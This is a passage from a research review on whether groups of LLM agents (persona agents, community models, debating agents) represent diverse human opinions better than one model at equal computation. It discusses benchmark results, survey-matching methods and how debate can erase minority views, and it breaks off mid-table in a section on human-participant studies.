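Fu and colleagues also changed the instructions for the model that judges OvertonBench responses. The judge originally assessed whether the response as a whole represents a given person, which tends to favour answers that take that person's side. With the new instructions, it assesses whether the response contains at least one clear view that matches the person's. This criterion suits Overton pluralism better, and they applied it to every system in the table. But it is easier to meet, and a person may not feel represented by an answer that mentions their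 view among nine others. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the change alters what the benchmark measures.

The result also depends on the classifier. With a different one, the trained Qwen2.5 3B scored 43.1 and the modular system 31.4 on situations with five reference views, but their scores were nearly equal on situations with ten (25.8 and 26.0). With a third classifier, the trained model scored higher on both types of situation.

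To separate the effect of training from the effect of having several agents, researchers would need to train the modular system on the same situations, for example by giving its summariser the same rewards. Without that experiment, the evidence shows that training for coverage can make a small single model competitive with an untrained group, but not that one model would beat a group after equal training. GPT-5.4 with a prompt also matched the modular system on the main test, so a developer with access to a strong model may need neither coverage training nor a group of agents.

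### When talking can add information

With equal computation, the question is instead what agents could learn from each other that one of them could not work out alone. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi partly answers this with a proposition about redundancy.

Let Y be whatever the system is trying to find out, X_shared the information that every agent receives, and X₁ to X_K the information that only agent 1, agent 2 and so on receive. The agents exchange messages, and H is the full transcript. I(Y; X | Z) stands for mutual information, which measures how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. The proposition is:

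if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0, then I(Y; H | X_shared) = 0

If the agents' private information adds nothing about Y to what their shared information already reveals, their messages add nothing either, because each message depends only on its sender's information, earlier messages and chance. An ideal reader who has the shared information therefore learns nothing more about Y from the transcript.

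Unlike an ideal reader, a real model may fail to draw a conclusion from information it already has, and more computation can help it do so. Discussion, longer reasoning and repeated sampling are all ways to use that computation. The proposition doesn't establish which works best, and it doesn't cover agents that can consult outside tools.

*PACE* applies this result to questions with right answers, but Y could also be the split of opinion among a city's residents. Suppose six persona agents run on one backbone and a designer writes a role description for each. The designer could give a single model the same information by putting all six descriptions in one prompt. The agents' discussion may bring out views that the backbone already contains, but it can't add information about residents' opinions that is missing from both the backbone and the descriptions.

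Community models and delegate agents can satisfy the condition for an information gain. A community model has learned from texts that the other models haven't, and a delegate has interviewed a person whom the other agents haven't. Agents built on different underlying models partly satisfy it, since their developers used different but overlapping training data.

Even then, the extra information comes from the texts and interviews. Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that if one model has the full context C, and agents pass on messages M derived from C, the messages contain no more information about the answer Y than C does (I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)). A model that could read all the residents' interviews and use them perfectly would therefore have at least as much information as one that read only the delegates' messages. Using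 separate delegates then needs another justification, such as residents not wanting to hand their interviews to a central system, or there being more interviews than one model can use well.

Private information also helps only if agents share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a "hidden profile", a task from social psychology in which the evidence that everyone sees points to the wrong choice. Each of five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy, and two of six others, which favoured the right option. All ran on Llama 3.1 8B. A single model with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. When the agents debated, they were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the four options, and used 23,604 tokens. Debate still beat a vote among agents that had the same partial evidence but didn't talk, which was right only 1% of the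 time and used nearly the same number of tokens.

Every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of cases. Most agents initially favoured the decoy, and an agent whose four peers agreed with it almost never changed its mind. A stronger model would probably do better, but delegates could fail in the same way. If most of them start from the same popular position, the one that knows why a street plan would harm its user may never mention the reason.

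### What a conversation costs

Agents that read each other's messages use more computation than the number of agents suggests. For K agents and T rounds, *PACE* gives the number of single-model samples that would use the same number of tokens:

k = KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r

Here r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model generates rather than reads. The formula assumes that from the second round on, each agent reads the other agents' latest messages.

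Six agents discussing a question for two rounds make 6 × 2 = 12 calls. In the second round, each agent reads five messages, or 30 in total. If r = 0.5, meaning the prompt and the answer are equally long, reading a message takes half as much computation as a sample, so the 30 messages add the equivalent of 15 samples. The discussion therefore uses as much computation as 27 samples from a single model. If a longer prompt reduced r to 0.2, it would use as much as 18.

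The same accounting works for a system in which six community models each comment once and a general model writes a summary. If the models are the same size and the texts the same length, writing the comments takes six samples' worth of computation, reading them takes three, and writing the summary takes one. The total is ten times what a single model uses to answer once.

### What happens at equal computation

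Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used this kind of accounting to re-examine nine published studies with 516 multi-agent set-ups. Most of them test reasoning, knowledge or coding. He compared the groups' accuracy with three kinds of single-model result:

| Single model | Groups' average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers once | −3.2 points |
| Answers several times and combines the answers | −5.1 points |
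| Has a matched resource, such as thinking tokens | −1.2 points |

In 123 comparisons, a group beat a model that answered once, and the same study also reported results for a model that answered several times. In 53 of these, the group's lead disappeared against the model that answered several times. Across the second and third rows, the groups did not come out ahead in 74% of comparisons.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that these averages don't describe research on agents in general. Six of the nine studies set out to audit claims about multi-agent systems, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 set-ups. The last row rests on only two studies, and the average for one of them, Tran and Kiela's, changes from slightly negative to slightly positive when one of their designs is left out. The audit supports the view that groups have no consistent advantage when resources are equal, but not the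 view that they are usually worse.

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget of thinking tokens most directly. They tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of questions that require chaining several facts. A single model could spend the whole budget on one line of reasoning, while the groups had to divide the same budget among their members. In one design, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In another, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic worked in parallel. In a third, several agents answered independently and a judge picked the best answer.

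| Budget in thinking tokens | Single model | Debate | Parallel roles | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

*Average accuracy across models and question sets, in per cent.*

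The single model did clearly worse than the groups at 100 tokens, a budget that Tran and Kiela consider too small for useful reasoning. Its lead was largest at around 1,000 tokens and had almost disappeared by 10,000. The budget was an upper limit that the models often didn't reach. It also excluded the tokens that agents used to read each other's messages, which favours the groups and makes their failure to outperform the single model at the larger budgets more convincing.

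Groups did better when the single model had trouble using its context. In tests with a budget of 1,000 tokens, Tran and Kiela replaced a growing share of the context with random words. The single model led when 30% of the words were random, but a sequence of agents that each handled one step was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics didn't put the agents ahead. Dividing thousands of residents' comments among agents might help, but these results suggest that length alone isn't a sufficient reason to do so.

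Results are similar when equal effort goes into tuning the prompts. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. All roles ran on the same Qwen2.5-7B model. An automatic search improved the prompts for the team and the single agent, with the same limit on model calls for each.

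On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the untuned agent succeeded 65.7% of the time, the tuned agent 75.4% and the tuned team 76.9%. The tuned team completed only two more tasks than the tuned agent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The team also needed 32.2 calls per task during the test, against 18.0 for the single agent, so the two used equal resources only for tuning. With so few tasks, a real advantage of several points for the team remains possible, but it would require 1.8 times as many calls. In a second test of 80 online shopping tasks, the team scored lower than the single agent, though this difference could also be chance.

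The search found no useful instructions for the planner or the critic and left both prompts empty. Dylan and colleagues conclude that roles on one small shared model had little room to differ. Persona agents may have the same problem, although a search that rewarded different opinions might have had another result.

### Right answers are not representation

All of these equal-computation experiments measure whether answers are correct, not whether they represent anyone, so they can't settle whether groups are better at representation. Their method of accounting for computation and the argument about information still apply to that question. The accuracy figures apply much less well, because some behaviour that harms accuracy may help representation.

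Breadth is one example. Tran and Kiela found that the sequence of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single model. This sometimes led the agents to the right answer and sometimes away from it. For Overton pluralism, considering more possibilities is part of the aim. But the agents wrote about twice as much text as the single model while reasoning, so a single model that wrote as much might have been just as broad.

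Debate can instead make agents' answers less diverse. In another experiment in *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered general knowledge and reasoning questions. After a three-round debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. Overall, debate was about as accurate as a vote that used the same number of tokens. On a question about values, the same pull towards agreement would remove minority positions, and there would be no answer key to reveal the loss.

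The same experiment included a "mixture of agents", in which one model call reads several answers and writes a new one. Of the designs tested, this is the most similar to community models with a summariser. It scored 7.2 points lower than a vote using the same amount of computation, although a vote would discard minority views on contested questions.

### Designing a budget-matched test of representation

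The obvious comparison for six community models and a summariser is a single model that writes six varied drafts and then merges them. By the accounting above, both use about ten samples. For the six agents that talk for two rounds, the single model could write and merge 18 drafts, using 28 samples. This is slightly more than the agents use, which *PACE* requires before crediting a group with a gain.

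Equal computation would still leave the community texts as an advantage for the group. A fuller test would compare four systems, all with the same general model to merge the drafts or comments:

| System | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| One model writes six drafts | – |
| One model, trained on all the community texts, writes six drafts | The texts |
| Six models, each trained on a random sixth of the texts, write one comment each | Separate models |
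| Six models, each trained on one community's texts, write one comment each | Division by community |

If most of the gain came between the first two rows, developers could get it by training a single model on better data. Only a gain in the last two rows would be evidence for separate agents, and only a gain in the last row would show that it matters which texts each agent receives. A control from *PACE*, in which agents receive messages about a different question, would show whether the content of the comments matters or just the extra text.

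Scoring should match the kind of pluralism being tested. Tests of Overton pluralism should measure coverage and validity at a fixed response length, using a reference list of views collected from people rather than a model. Tests of distributional pluralism should measure the distance from each human group's real answers as well as from those of the whole population. They should also adjust the single model to be as uncertain as the group of agents, so that the agents can't win through averaging alone.

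The benchmark studies of community models and personas do not match this design, so the coverage gains they report may come from more data and computation rather than from separate agents.

### Practical reasons for separate agents

Even if a single model did equally well in such a test, a developer might prefer separate agents because they are easier to change. Adding a community requires only one more small model, while OP-GRPO would need new reference views and another round of training. Fu and colleagues used eight high-end processors to train their 8-billion-parameter model. However, a developer can also put a new community's texts in a single model's prompt, without any training, which makes the advantage of separate agents smaller.

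Another reason to use community models is that they leave the main model's weights unchanged. OP-GRPO changes those weights, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial model. This argument is strongest for a public body or a charity that wants to influence how a company's model answers, and it doesn't apply to the company itself.

Separate agents also leave a record, so anyone can compare the six comments with the summary and see that the model dropped one community's view. OP-GRPO's list of perspectives allows a similar check, but neither the list nor the training links a view to the people who hold it. If a community objects that an answer misrepresents it, the developer of a modular system can examine a specific model. However, the record is useful only if someone checks it, and a readable comment may still be a stereotype.

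Getting these benefits from a group of agents costs money for every answer, while most of the cost of training a single model comes at the start. A service that answers millions of questions for a stable set of communities would probably save money by training one model. A city that runs a few consultations a year, each with different groups of residents, might find it cheaper to add and remove agents.

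## Survey and debate experiments with agents assigned to cultures

Using separate agents is worth the extra computation only if they differ from one another in the same ways as the people they represent. Persona agents, such as a Brazilian and a Nigerian played by the same underlying model, are the easiest kind to create. Researchers can check these agents' answers against international surveys, which thousands of people have already completed.

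### A score for how much agents differ

In *Beyond Alignment*, Shaoyang Xu and colleagues assigned one agent each to Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. Each agent's system prompt named its country and asked for answers "based on typical cultural values" there. The agents then answered 223 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, each with options ordered along a scale of opinion. They repeated the experiment with 18 underlying models.

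Most earlier studies of this kind measured alignment, meaning how close each agent's answers are to those of people in its own country. A few "cultural alignment" scores don't involve people's answers. For example, the score that rises from 0.208 to 0.820 in *Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reflects whether a system picks agents from relevant regions. Even a score based on people's answers can miss a problem, because each agent's answers can be fairly close to those of its own country and still be too similar to the other agents' answers.

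*Beyond Alignment* therefore adds a measure of value diversity. For two agents with answers x and y, the distance is

d(x, y) = √(Σ (x_k − y_k)²) / √(Σ Δ_k²)

where Δ_k is the largest possible difference on question k, such as 3 when there are four options. The distance is 0 if the agents agree on everything and 1 if they are at opposite ends of every scale. Pairwise diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents, multiplied by 100.

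Suppose three agents answer one question with four options and another with five. The denominator is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

| Agent | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

Agents 1 and 2 are 3/5 = 0.6 apart, agents 2 and 3 are 4/5 = 0.8 apart, and agents 1 and 3 are 5/5 = 1 apart. The average distance is 0.8, so the group scores 80. A second measure, structural diversity, averages only the shortest set of distances that connects all the agents. Here those distances are 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.7, for a score of 70.

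For the human reference, Xu and colleagues replaced each agent's answers with the most common answers in its country.

| Group of five | Pairwise diversity | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (lowest) | 20.44 | 16.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.06 | 19.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 | 22.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.98 | 29.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest) | 36.12 | 29.60 |
| Most common answers in the five countries | 44.07 | 39.37 |

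None of the 18 groups reached the human level of disagreement. The formula takes a square root, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. In squared terms, the best group has only about two thirds as much disagreement as the countries. Newer models did not generally score higher. For example, GPT-5.4 scored lower than both GPT-5 mini (31.43) and GPT-4o mini (25.46).

Diversity and alignment were almost unrelated across the 18 groups (r = −0.12). With so few groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Perfectly aligned agents would have exactly the human level of diversity, but when alignment is imperfect, a group can do well on one measure and worse on the other. For example, the agents on Grok 3 were close to their countries but also close to each other, while those on Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more but matched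 their countries less well.

Agents that picked at random among four options would have a diversity score of about 53, well above those of the five countries, so a high score does not by itself show that agents represent human preferences.

### Mixing models, countries and numbers of agents

If users in each country chose their own model, the agents would run on a mixture of backbones. Xu and colleagues scored all 1.89 million ways of assigning 18 backbones to five agents. The most diverse mixture scored 1.65 points higher than the best single-backbone group, which closes about a fifth of the gap. Another mixture scored 3.18 points higher on diversity and 1.21 points higher on alignment than a comparable single-backbone group. Because these are the best results from so many combinations of noisy answers, a new run would probably show smaller gains.

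Choosing other countries didn't close the gap either. Xu and colleagues tried every set of five from 19 countries with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most sets scored between 20 and 30, and the best set for each model scored between 29.2 and 35.5.

For each group size from 2 to 19, the study compared the most diverse set of agents with the most diverse set of real countries. The agents were fairly close to the countries in diversity when groups were small but fell further short as the groups grew. One likely reason is that two agents can be assigned countries that the model distinguishes well, whereas a group of 19 also includes countries that it barely tells apart.

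To see whether diversity affects decisions, Xu and colleagues ran a participatory budgeting exercise, modelled on schemes in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In each group, five agents each chose four projects from a list of 13, such as green energy, public safety cameras and language support for immigrants. Each agent voted 20 times, for a total of 400 votes per group. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the backbone, the group representing the least diverse set of countries gave most of its votes to a few projects, while the group representing the most diverse set spread its votes much more widely. Two other backbones showed the same pattern.

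However, the two groups represented different countries. If the countries in the first group have similar priorities, concentrated votes would accurately reflect them. A language model wrote the projects, and the study has no data on which ones people in those countries would have funded. The study shows that agents with varied survey answers also cast varied votes, but it can't show which group's budget was more representative.

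### What the human reference leaves out

The figure of 44.07 describes five sets of majority answers, which can exaggerate how much countries differ. If 51% of people in one country say yes and 51% in another say no, the two populations are nearly identical, but the reference places them at opposite ends of the scale.

It also leaves out all disagreement within countries. An agent that always gives the most common Nigerian answer gets a perfect alignment score, even though it represents none of the Nigerians who disagree. The agents are following the prompt, which asks for typical values, but this makes the experiment a test of how well they reproduce typical national views. The survey answers also date from 2017 to 2020.

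Random variation in the models' answers has the opposite effect and hides part of the gap. When Xu and colleagues assigned all five agents to China, the groups had pairwise diversity scores between 4.57 and 15.21, depending on the backbone, none of which can come from cultural differences. If random variation combined with real differences in the way independent errors do, removing 15.21 from the top score of 36.12 would leave about 32.8. Xu and colleagues don't assume the noise can simply be subtracted, but they conclude that the real diversity is probably lower than the raw scores. The majority answers of large survey samples contain much less such noise.

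### Why personas flatten groups and caricature them

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) trace the weakness of persona agents to how developers train models. Text on the internet rarely records its author's identity, and a phrase such as "a blind person" is often written by a sighted person describing blind people. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people write.

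To test this, they compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, members of the group answered as themselves and outsiders imitated them. The models answered the same questions in their own words, 100 times per identity. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, each model's answers were compared with both sets of human answers on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

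Answering as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned in one response on immigration being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Similar errors appeared for women and Generation Z on political questions, but not on the task of judging whether a message was toxic.

Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. This supports the explanation, since names often appear next to text that their owners wrote. Using names made less difference for white men and women.

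The models' answers were also too uniform. On nearly every measure, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from people with the same identity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, didn't solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's text became incoherent, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. In the open-ended writing tests of *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, higher temperatures did widen coverage, but models still fell furthest behind people on the most unusual human responses.

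Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the uniformity to training that rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. This can't fully explain it, because a model that fitted its training text perfectly would produce rare answers as often as people do. Later tuning probably contributes too, as the entropy figures for ChatGPT in the health tests suggested.

Demographic identities may be unnecessary if the aim is only to collect more ideas. Random personas with pets and favourite meals usually gave more varied answers than personas defined by race, gender or age, although some of that variety came from mentions of the pets and meals. EthosAgents builds personas around values and roles in a situation, so it already relies less on demographic labels.

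More recent work suggests that flattening the variation within groups can also exaggerate the differences between them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and asked how each person would answer. On confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real respondents' answers, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60–69%.

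For example, suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group support a plan. Group membership explains only 4% of the variation in support, because both groups contain many supporters and many opponents. If persona agents always give their group's majority answer, all the agents in the first group support the plan and all those in the second oppose it, so group membership explains 100% of the variation.

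This result and the finding in *Beyond Alignment* that agents from different countries were too similar can both be true, because the studies measure different things. For example, most people in one country might choose 1 on a four-point scale and most in another might choose 4, with many dissenters in both. If a model always answers 2 for the first country and 3 for the second, its agents are only a third as far apart as the two majorities, but nationality fully determines their answers, which it doesn't do among people.

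Larger models didn't overstate how much group membership explains people's answers any less than smaller ones did. In the US survey, the median overstatement for single answers was 0.081 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.026 with Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 1 would mean that group membership fully explained the model's answers and didn't explain people's at all. A city using such agents to find out which group most wants a change could easily pick the wrong one. In similar comparisons, Chen and colleagues found that the models picked the wrong group 50–72% of the time.

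The models also didn't predict individuals' answers well. On the World Values Survey, they were right 17.0–24.9% of the time when they had to give one answer, while a lookup table of the usual answers from people with similar demographics was right 38.8% of the time.

An agent can't infer much about an individual from demographic characteristics. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Hu and Collier found that these characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites evidence that demographic prompts don't consistently bring a model's responses closer to a group's and sometimes move them further away.

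The models matched population totals better when Chen and colleagues had them give a probability for each option instead of one answer per profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's answers on the World Values Survey fell from 0.274 to 0.037. But the median overstatement hardly changed, from 0.107 to 0.103. This is close to what Wu and Bodhwani had warned about, that a model could match a population's total while misrepresenting the groups in it.

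### Choosing and weighting agents to fit a survey

If personas don't reliably represent the groups they are named after, a designer could select agents by their answers instead. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) does this in two stages.

The first stage creates up to 300 varied agents, all running on the same underlying model, without using any human answers. A language model writes each agent's profile from a set of attributes, such as political ideology or a cognitive bias. The system measures how evenly the agents' answers are spread over each question's options. It then creates more agents with the kinds of attributes that produce disagreement where other agents agree. When nearly all the agents give the same answer to a question, it looks for new attributes.

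The second stage uses real survey results to give each agent j a weight w_j. It minimises

Σ (r_ik − Σ w_j d_j,ik)² + α Σ |w_j|

where r_ik is the share of people who chose option k on question i, and d_j,ik is 1 if agent j chose it and 0 otherwise. The first sum is over all questions and options. The penalty α makes it costly to use many agents, so most weights become zero and a small group remains. A further term keeps the predicted shares for each question adding up to about 1.

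Suppose a survey in the invented city, with its 50/30/20 split, asks whether to expand the car-free streets at all and whether to do so without exemptions. 80% say yes to the first question and 50% to the second. One agent answers yes to both, another answers yes only to the first, and a third answers no to both. With equal weights, the agents predict 67% support on the first question and 33% on the second. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they match both results exactly.

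Wang, Khoo and Wang tested the method on 14 waves of the American Trends Panel, a survey of US adults, with 67 to 139 questions per wave. They fitted the weights on 85% of the questions and predicted the answers to the rest.

| Source of the agents | Mean squared error | Typical error per option |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to Proxies | 0.014 | 12 points |
| A model asked to write diverse profiles | 0.025 | 16 points |
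| Profiles based on US census data | 0.029 | 17 points |

All three rows use the same method of fitting weights, so the difference comes from the pool of agents. Fitting the weights mattered even more. On one wave, weighting the agents equally instead raised the error from 0.0087 to 0.0332, or from about 9 to 18 points per option. Collina and colleagues found that equal weights also did worse when they combined models to match human film ratings.

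Wang, Khoo and Wang prove that different sets of agents can reproduce the same population, so an agent's weight doesn't show how many people resemble it. In their test on Hong Kong, agents created for the United States and reweighted to fit Hong Kong's survey results predicted its answers to held-out questions better on average than agents created for Hong Kong. But the Hong Kong agents did better more often on questions where the two populations differ most.

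The method works well against persona flattening when the aim is distributional pluralism, because it corrects the combined result without needing any individual agent to be accurate. It costs about 80 cents per survey. But it needs many real answers from the population in question, and its weights are meant only for other questions in the same survey, so a city couldn't use it to learn what residents think about a subject nobody has asked them about.

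The table compares groups of agents only with one another. A separate test on the World Values Survey compares a group with a single model, which Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on about 8,400 entries from 46 countries. Prompts to Proxies used 172 to 185 entries per location, and its ensemble of agents reached a similarity to people's answers of 0.71–0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. The fine-tuned model reached 0.78, but the ensemble identified the most common answer more often. The ensemble needs little data, though the single model was at least as good at matching the proportion of people who gave each answer.

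### Debating whether conduct fits a norm

In all the experiments above, agents answer separately. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) instead has two agents discuss about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. They decide whether a character's behaviour follows local etiquette, breaks it or does neither. Each agent answers, comments on the other's answer, then answers again. If they still disagree, a third model reads the exchange and decides.

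Ki and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models came from developers with different training data and languages. Both agents in a pair read the relevant norm before answering, but neither represented a culture. The judge was Gemma 2 27B, which has 27 billion parameters.

| Approach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One small model, without the norm | 48.6% |
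| One small model, with the norm | 66.9% |
| One small model that also reviews its own answer | 68.9% |
| Two small models that debate, with the judge | 76.3% |
| The 27-billion-parameter model alone, with the norm | 79.2% |

After debate and judging, 20 of the 21 pairs did better than either model alone. Accuracy also became slightly more even across regions, averaging 97.2% of the level for English-speaking countries, compared with 96.0% for single models.

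The best pairs matched the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter model, but that model was also their judge. There is some evidence that the small models could match it without a judge. In one version, where agents could choose between debating and reviewing their own answers, Gemma 2 9B reached 79.6% after talking to EXAONE 3, before any judge was involved. A full debate takes six calls to small models, which is probably more computation than one call to the larger model, so a comparison at equal compute favours the single large model.

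Reading one sentence about the relevant norm also helped a small model more than debate did. The sentence raised accuracy by about 18 points, and the debate and its judge added about 9 more. Both agents had already read the norm, so the debate mostly helped them apply it.

### How debate can raise accuracy and lose views

The etiquette test has one correct label per story, so a good debate ends in agreement. Both agents were right on 29.5% of stories before the debate and 63.7% after it. Most of the gain came from stories where they had first disagreed. A system meant to keep a range of views would need to preserve some of that disagreement.

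Suppose two agents, X and Y, each answer ten questions on behalf of a different community. The communities agree on six questions and differ on the other four. X is right about its community every time. Y is wrong on three of the six shared questions and right on everything else, so the agents disagree on seven questions. After a discussion, Y copies X's answers on the three it had wrong and on two of the four where the communities differ. Y's accuracy rises from 7 to 8 out of 10, but only two of the four real disagreements remain in the agents' answers.

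*Beyond Alignment* found a mild version of this. Each national agent saw the other four agents' answers to the same question, labelled by culture but without arguments, and then answered again. Diversity fell on all six backbones tested, by 1.27 points on average, while alignment generally rose by a smaller amount. Xu and colleagues started from a theory that contact with other groups can strengthen people's sense of difference, but the agents moved towards each other. Over five rounds, none of the groups recovered its original diversity.

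The drop is small compared with the gap of at least 8 points before the agents interacted. Some of the drop may also come from reduced random variation, since an agent that sees four other answers can copy them.

Actual debates produce much stronger agreement. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents discussed questions for twelve rounds. Of the groups that disagreed at first, 94–99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% when agents only reflected on their answers. The convergence therefore seems to come more from exchanging messages than from reconsidering. Groups usually settled on the answer that two of the three agents had given at the start, even when it was wrong.

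Debating agents move toward agreement even when they aren't instructed to find common ground. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports 362 debates without that instruction, run on Llama 3.2 3B with a neutral moderator. The agents' arguments varied most in the first round and then narrowed, and their final positions were more alike after seven rounds than after three. A model this small may be easier to sway than a current one, but the agents in *Who Convinced Whom?* and *Beyond Alignment* also moved toward agreement.

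Agents may agree on a position that isn't a fair compromise. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) compares agents to the atoms of a magnet, which line up with their neighbours. If each agent has a slight bias, tends to conform, and gives answers with little randomness, the group can lock into the biased position. Mixing different kinds of agents made this less likely, which is a better argument for mixed backbones than the small gain in survey diversity. The experiments reduced every opinion to one of two options, so they can't show what happens to more complicated views.

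Agents can also end up outside the range of their starting opinions. In standard mathematical models of discussion, each person moves towards an average of other people's views. If three agents think that 40%, 50% and 60% of a street budget should go to car-free zones, their discussion could never end at 70% under these models. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents from some model families do go outside the starting range. One possible cause is that agents drift towards the answer the underlying model tends to give. The group could then recommend a budget that none of the people it represents asked for.

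People change their minds in discussions too, so convergence isn't always a failure. If a good argument would have persuaded the residents themselves, an agent that changes its answer in response may still be representing them. But the agent's change is no evidence that the residents would have changed their minds. A system meant to show the range of views can avoid this problem by collecting every agent's answer before any discussion, as *Modular Pluralism* does with its six comments. A system that has to reach a decision could record the first answers alongside the final one, so that residents can see which positions the agents dropped and object if they aren't persuaded by the argument for dropping them.

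## Studies with human participants

Survey answers and reference lists are only stand-ins for people's own judgment of whether an AI system has represented them. Some researchers have asked people directly or compared an agent's choices with those of the person it is meant to represent. Most of these studies weren't designed to compare a group of agents with a single model, so their relevance here depends on what each one varied.

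### How represented people feel by one model's answer

OvertonBench, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues used with altered scoring, comes from a study with human participants. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative US sample of 1,208 people and used 60 contested questions. Participants gave their own opinions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight language models represented their view. They gave 28,992 ratings, or 24 per person.

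For each question, the scoring method groups participants with similar opinions. An answer covers a group if the group's average rating reaches 4, and the answer's score is the share of groups it covers. Suppose an answer about the car-free streets gets average ratings of 4.4 from residents who want broad expansion, 3.9 from those who want exemptions and 2.5 from those who want no change. It covers one group of three and scores 0.33. If the second group's average rose by 0.1, the score would double to 0.67.

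The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, so a typical answer missed about six in ten opinion groups. The share of participants who felt ignored may be different, because the groups vary in size and a group with an average rating of 3.9 counts as missed. It may also be impossible for any single answer to get a perfect score. A resident who wants no change might never give a 4 to a text that spends two thirds of its length on the case for expansion, even if the text states her view accurately. Fu and colleagues' altered scoring largely avoids this problem.

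Asking people is expensive, so the benchmark also has an automatic judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that its scores have a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, so it puts systems in nearly the same order as people do. Its scores could still be wrong for particular groups, and Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automatic judges against people, especially for perspectives that the judge is unlikely to represent well.

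All eight systems were single models, so the study measures how much room there is for improvement but doesn't show whether a group of agents would do better. Fu and colleagues later tested the modular system on the same questions and found no clear advantage.

### Simulated focus groups and real audiences

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry et al., 2025) presents a software library for building groups of agents. The paper directly compares a group with a single model, using human judges.

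An agent is a language model with a task and, optionally, a persona. The structure determines whose answers each agent reads. In an ensemble, all agents answer separately. In a chain, each agent reads earlier answers before it writes, and in a debate, two agents reply to each other. In a graph, the designer chooses every connection, so one agent's answer can go to many others and have more influence on the result. A moderator summarises the discussion at the end without taking part in it.

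The personas can come from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US citizens about politics. The software picks a real respondent, using the survey's weights so that the draw reflects the population, and turns that person's demographics and political positions into a prompt. Twenty random draws give 20 descriptions that roughly match the electorate. A designer can also restrict the draw, for example to conservatives or to Californians under 40. The agents may not answer as those respondents would, because personas can greatly understate the differences within the groups they portray.

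In three experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether simulated focus groups could write texts that appeal to real members of an audience. Participants saw pairs of texts in random order, one from a single model and one from a simulated focus group, and picked the one they preferred without knowing which was which.

| Text | Participants | Choices | Chose the group's text | 95% interval |
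|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel company | 20 conservatives | 300 | 88% | 84–91% |
| Charter school | 20 liberal parents | 300 | 69% | 63–74% |
| Homeless shelter nearby | 20 liberals | 200 | 66% | 60–73% |

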